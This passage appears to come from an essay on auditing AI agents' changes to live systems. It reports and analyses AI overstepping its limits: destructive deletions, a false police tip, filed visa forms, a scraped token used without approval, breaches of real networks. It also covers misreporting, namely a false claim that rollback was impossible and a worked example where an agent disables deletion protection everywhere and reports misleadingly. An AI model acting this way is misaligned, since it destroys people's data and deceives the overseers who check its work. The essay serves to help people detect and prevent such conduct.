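The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he therefore could not roll it back, but the rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options he had. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but text it produced after the event is poor evidence of what went wrong.

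Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code. Unlike Lemkin's instructions, the separation should work even if an agent disobeys.

### Amazon: wide permissions and no published approval

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

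Amazon blames the interruption on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that any other tool or a person typing commands could have caused the same thing. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

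Neither side has published what was approved, which matters more here than whether the AI or the user was at fault. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, an Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, but users can configure this. The engineer may have switched the prompts off or clicked "yes" to each one without reading it. In the first case, the only approval was probably a general instruction to fix the problem. In the second, the engineer approved the deletion, so Kiro did not diverge from the approval.

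Permissions determine what an account can do, not what anyone agreed it should do, so they can't be used to tell whether a change was approved. Amazon has made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so an engineer could apparently get that access previously without a second person's agreement.

### Anthropic: forms that nobody had ruled out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models went further than its staff intended. Most of these cases involved some form of approval, but what was approved varied.

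On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the tip form to send the police a made-up sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's rules forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". An auditor who compared the tip with those rules might well have found no breach, because the fault was in the instructions themselves, as it was with the locked gateway at Optus. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September.

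*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. According to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), the agents did this after practice environments failed to load. If that is right, staff had approved one target and the agents used another, as when an engineer upgrades the firewalls at the wrong site.

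In a third case, a researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the usual fee. The researcher presumably wanted the data, so the result would have passed a check. A reviewer would have had to examine the model's steps to find that it had obtained the data in a way nobody approved. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for this pattern, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

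No rate can be calculated from these cases because the total number of tasks is not given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate for a very unusual task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The approval covered only an attack on the simulated network, even though the model could reach the internet. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate can't be applied to routine maintenance.

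### Three test databases

Suppose the bank asks an agent to delete three old test databases. The approved request reads: "Delete test-1, test-2 and test-3. Back up each one first, and keep the backups for 30 days. Change nothing else." A minute later the agent reports: "I backed up and deleted the three test databases."

To check this, the bank takes the list of actions from the database platform's own log, which the agent cannot edit. The agent has its own account, which keeps its entries separate from the engineers'.

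| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00:04 | Back up test-1, keep for 30 days | Done |
| 21:00:09 | Delete test-1 | Done |
| 21:00:11 | Delete test-2 | Refused: deletion protection is on |
| 21:00:14 | Switch off deletion protection for all databases | Done |
| 21:00:16 | Delete test-2 | Done |
| 21:00:18 | Back up test-2, keep for 30 days | Failed: no such database |
| 21:00:22 | Back up test-13, keep for 3 days | Done |
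| 21:00:27 | Delete test-13 | Done |

The reviewer then compares the log and the live system with the request, one aspect at a time:

| | Approved | Found on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | test-1, test-2, test-3 | test-1, test-2, test-13 |
| Values | Three backups, kept for 30 days | One kept for 30 days, one for 3 days and one missing |
| Order of steps | Back up, then delete | For test-2, delete and then try to back up |
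| Resulting state | Three databases gone, everything else as before | test-3 still there, test-13 gone, protection off everywhere |
| Record | An accurate account of the work | A summary that mentions none of these differences |

A reviewer who only counted deletions would find three approved and three carried out. Software that only checked for an open request would accept all eight log entries. Checking each approved change against the log shows that test-3 was never deleted, and checking each log entry against the request shows that deleting test-13 and switching off the protection were not approved.

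Some of this is urgent. The backup of test-13 will expire in three days, and the team that owns the database may not open it before then. The data in test-2 are lost unless the platform keeps its own copies. The missing deletion protection will do no harm until somebody tries to delete the wrong database, possibly a live one, and the deletion goes through.

The request was to delete test-2 and alter nothing else, but the agent removed the protection from every database. Permission to delete test-2 could reasonably imply permission to remove that database's protection, but not the protection on the others. A careful engineer would probably have stopped when the deletion was refused and asked why someone had protected an old test database.

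The reviewer should also compare full lists of the databases and settings from before and after the work. This would expose an action that the log doesn't record or that the agent carried out through another account.

Antipov (2026) describes a real case of this kind from July 2026, in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer recovered only part of the data from backups. The source's title, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), is how the agent reported its mistake. An agent can therefore report a mistake frankly and usefully, but the bank would still need the log to check whether such a report is accurate.

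### Finding all the agent's actions

An auditor's first concern about a sample, that it may come from an incomplete list, also applies to AI agents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had got into real outside systems, and disclosed three. In August, while assembling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, although the models in those tests also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

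In all four tests, staff told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection. The instructions were wrong about the system, just as Telstra's documents were wrong about its time server. An auditor who compared Claude's actions only with the instructions would have had to assume that every target was simulated.

Agents are easier to audit than people in one respect, because the software that runs an agent can save every command it sends and every reply it gets. That transcript is much better evidence than the agent's summary. The bank would still want the platform's log, because the transcript doesn't show what happened on the other machine after a command arrived.

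### Too many actions for people to read

An AI agent can act too quickly for a colleague to step in before the next command, as they could when watching an engineer type. The eight entries in the database log span 23 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged incident in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 470 files a second. With an agent, a second person has to approve the exact commands in advance, or the software has to pause before the risky ones. Delaying permanent deletion, as Atlassian planned to do after its outage, would also help.

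Sampling still works for common problems. If the bank's agents do thousands of small jobs a month, 299 clean comparisons would rule out a divergence rate of 1% or more, just as they would for engineers. But a sample that size is very unlikely to catch rare, serious cases. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad. If those four were the only ones, a random sample of 299 transcripts would have had about a 2.5 in a million chance of including any.

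Anthropic therefore had software examine every transcript. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but the test was small. A search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it might share the blind spots of the Claude models it was checking. A bank could at least use another company's model and have people read a random selection of the transcripts that neither pass flagged.

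### One author for the request and the report

The same agent may write the change request, choose the method, make the change and fill in the closing report. All four will probably agree, but this is weak evidence that the change was correct, because a mistake in the request can carry through to the report. For example, if the agent confused the names test-3 and test-13 while drafting the request, the manager would approve the wrong name and every later comparison would match.

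Deliberate concealment is harder to assess. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic presents simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change. Simulations can't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, but they are a good reason not to let an agent edit the log that people will use to check its work.

Adding a second agent to check the first one's work helps only if the second agent has separate information. If it only compares the first agent's summary with the request, it has not checked the change itself. To do that, it would need to read the platform's log and the live settings, as a human reviewer would.

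### Approvals too vague to compare

A typical change request lists what an engineer may do, and anything else needs another request. The rules for the model that wrote to the police instead listed a few forbidden actions, without restricting anything else. A reviewer can check whether the model took any of the forbidden actions, but cannot match each action to an approval, because no approval is that specific. Blanket changes cause the same problem in ordinary IT work, though an approval for a quarter's changes to router settings at least limits the work to routers.

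People often use an agent because they don't want to specify every step. Someone who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow can't list the commands in advance, because nobody knows the cause yet. GitLab had a smaller version of this problem with the network addresses of its new servers, so it approved the plan first and the addresses later. Similarly, an agent could investigate without altering anything, propose exact changes, and wait for approval. The reviewer could then compare the approved changes with what the agent did. The bank could also issue a password that works only for the databases named in the approval.

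This takes time, and a person who gets 50 such proposals a day may soon approve them all without reading them. It is probably worthwhile for deletions and other changes that are hard to reverse. For other changes, the approver could at least name the systems the agent may alter and the expected result. If the bank's request had read "clean up the test databases", the reviewer could still have objected to the missing protection on live databases, but would have had no grounds to say that test-13 should have been kept.
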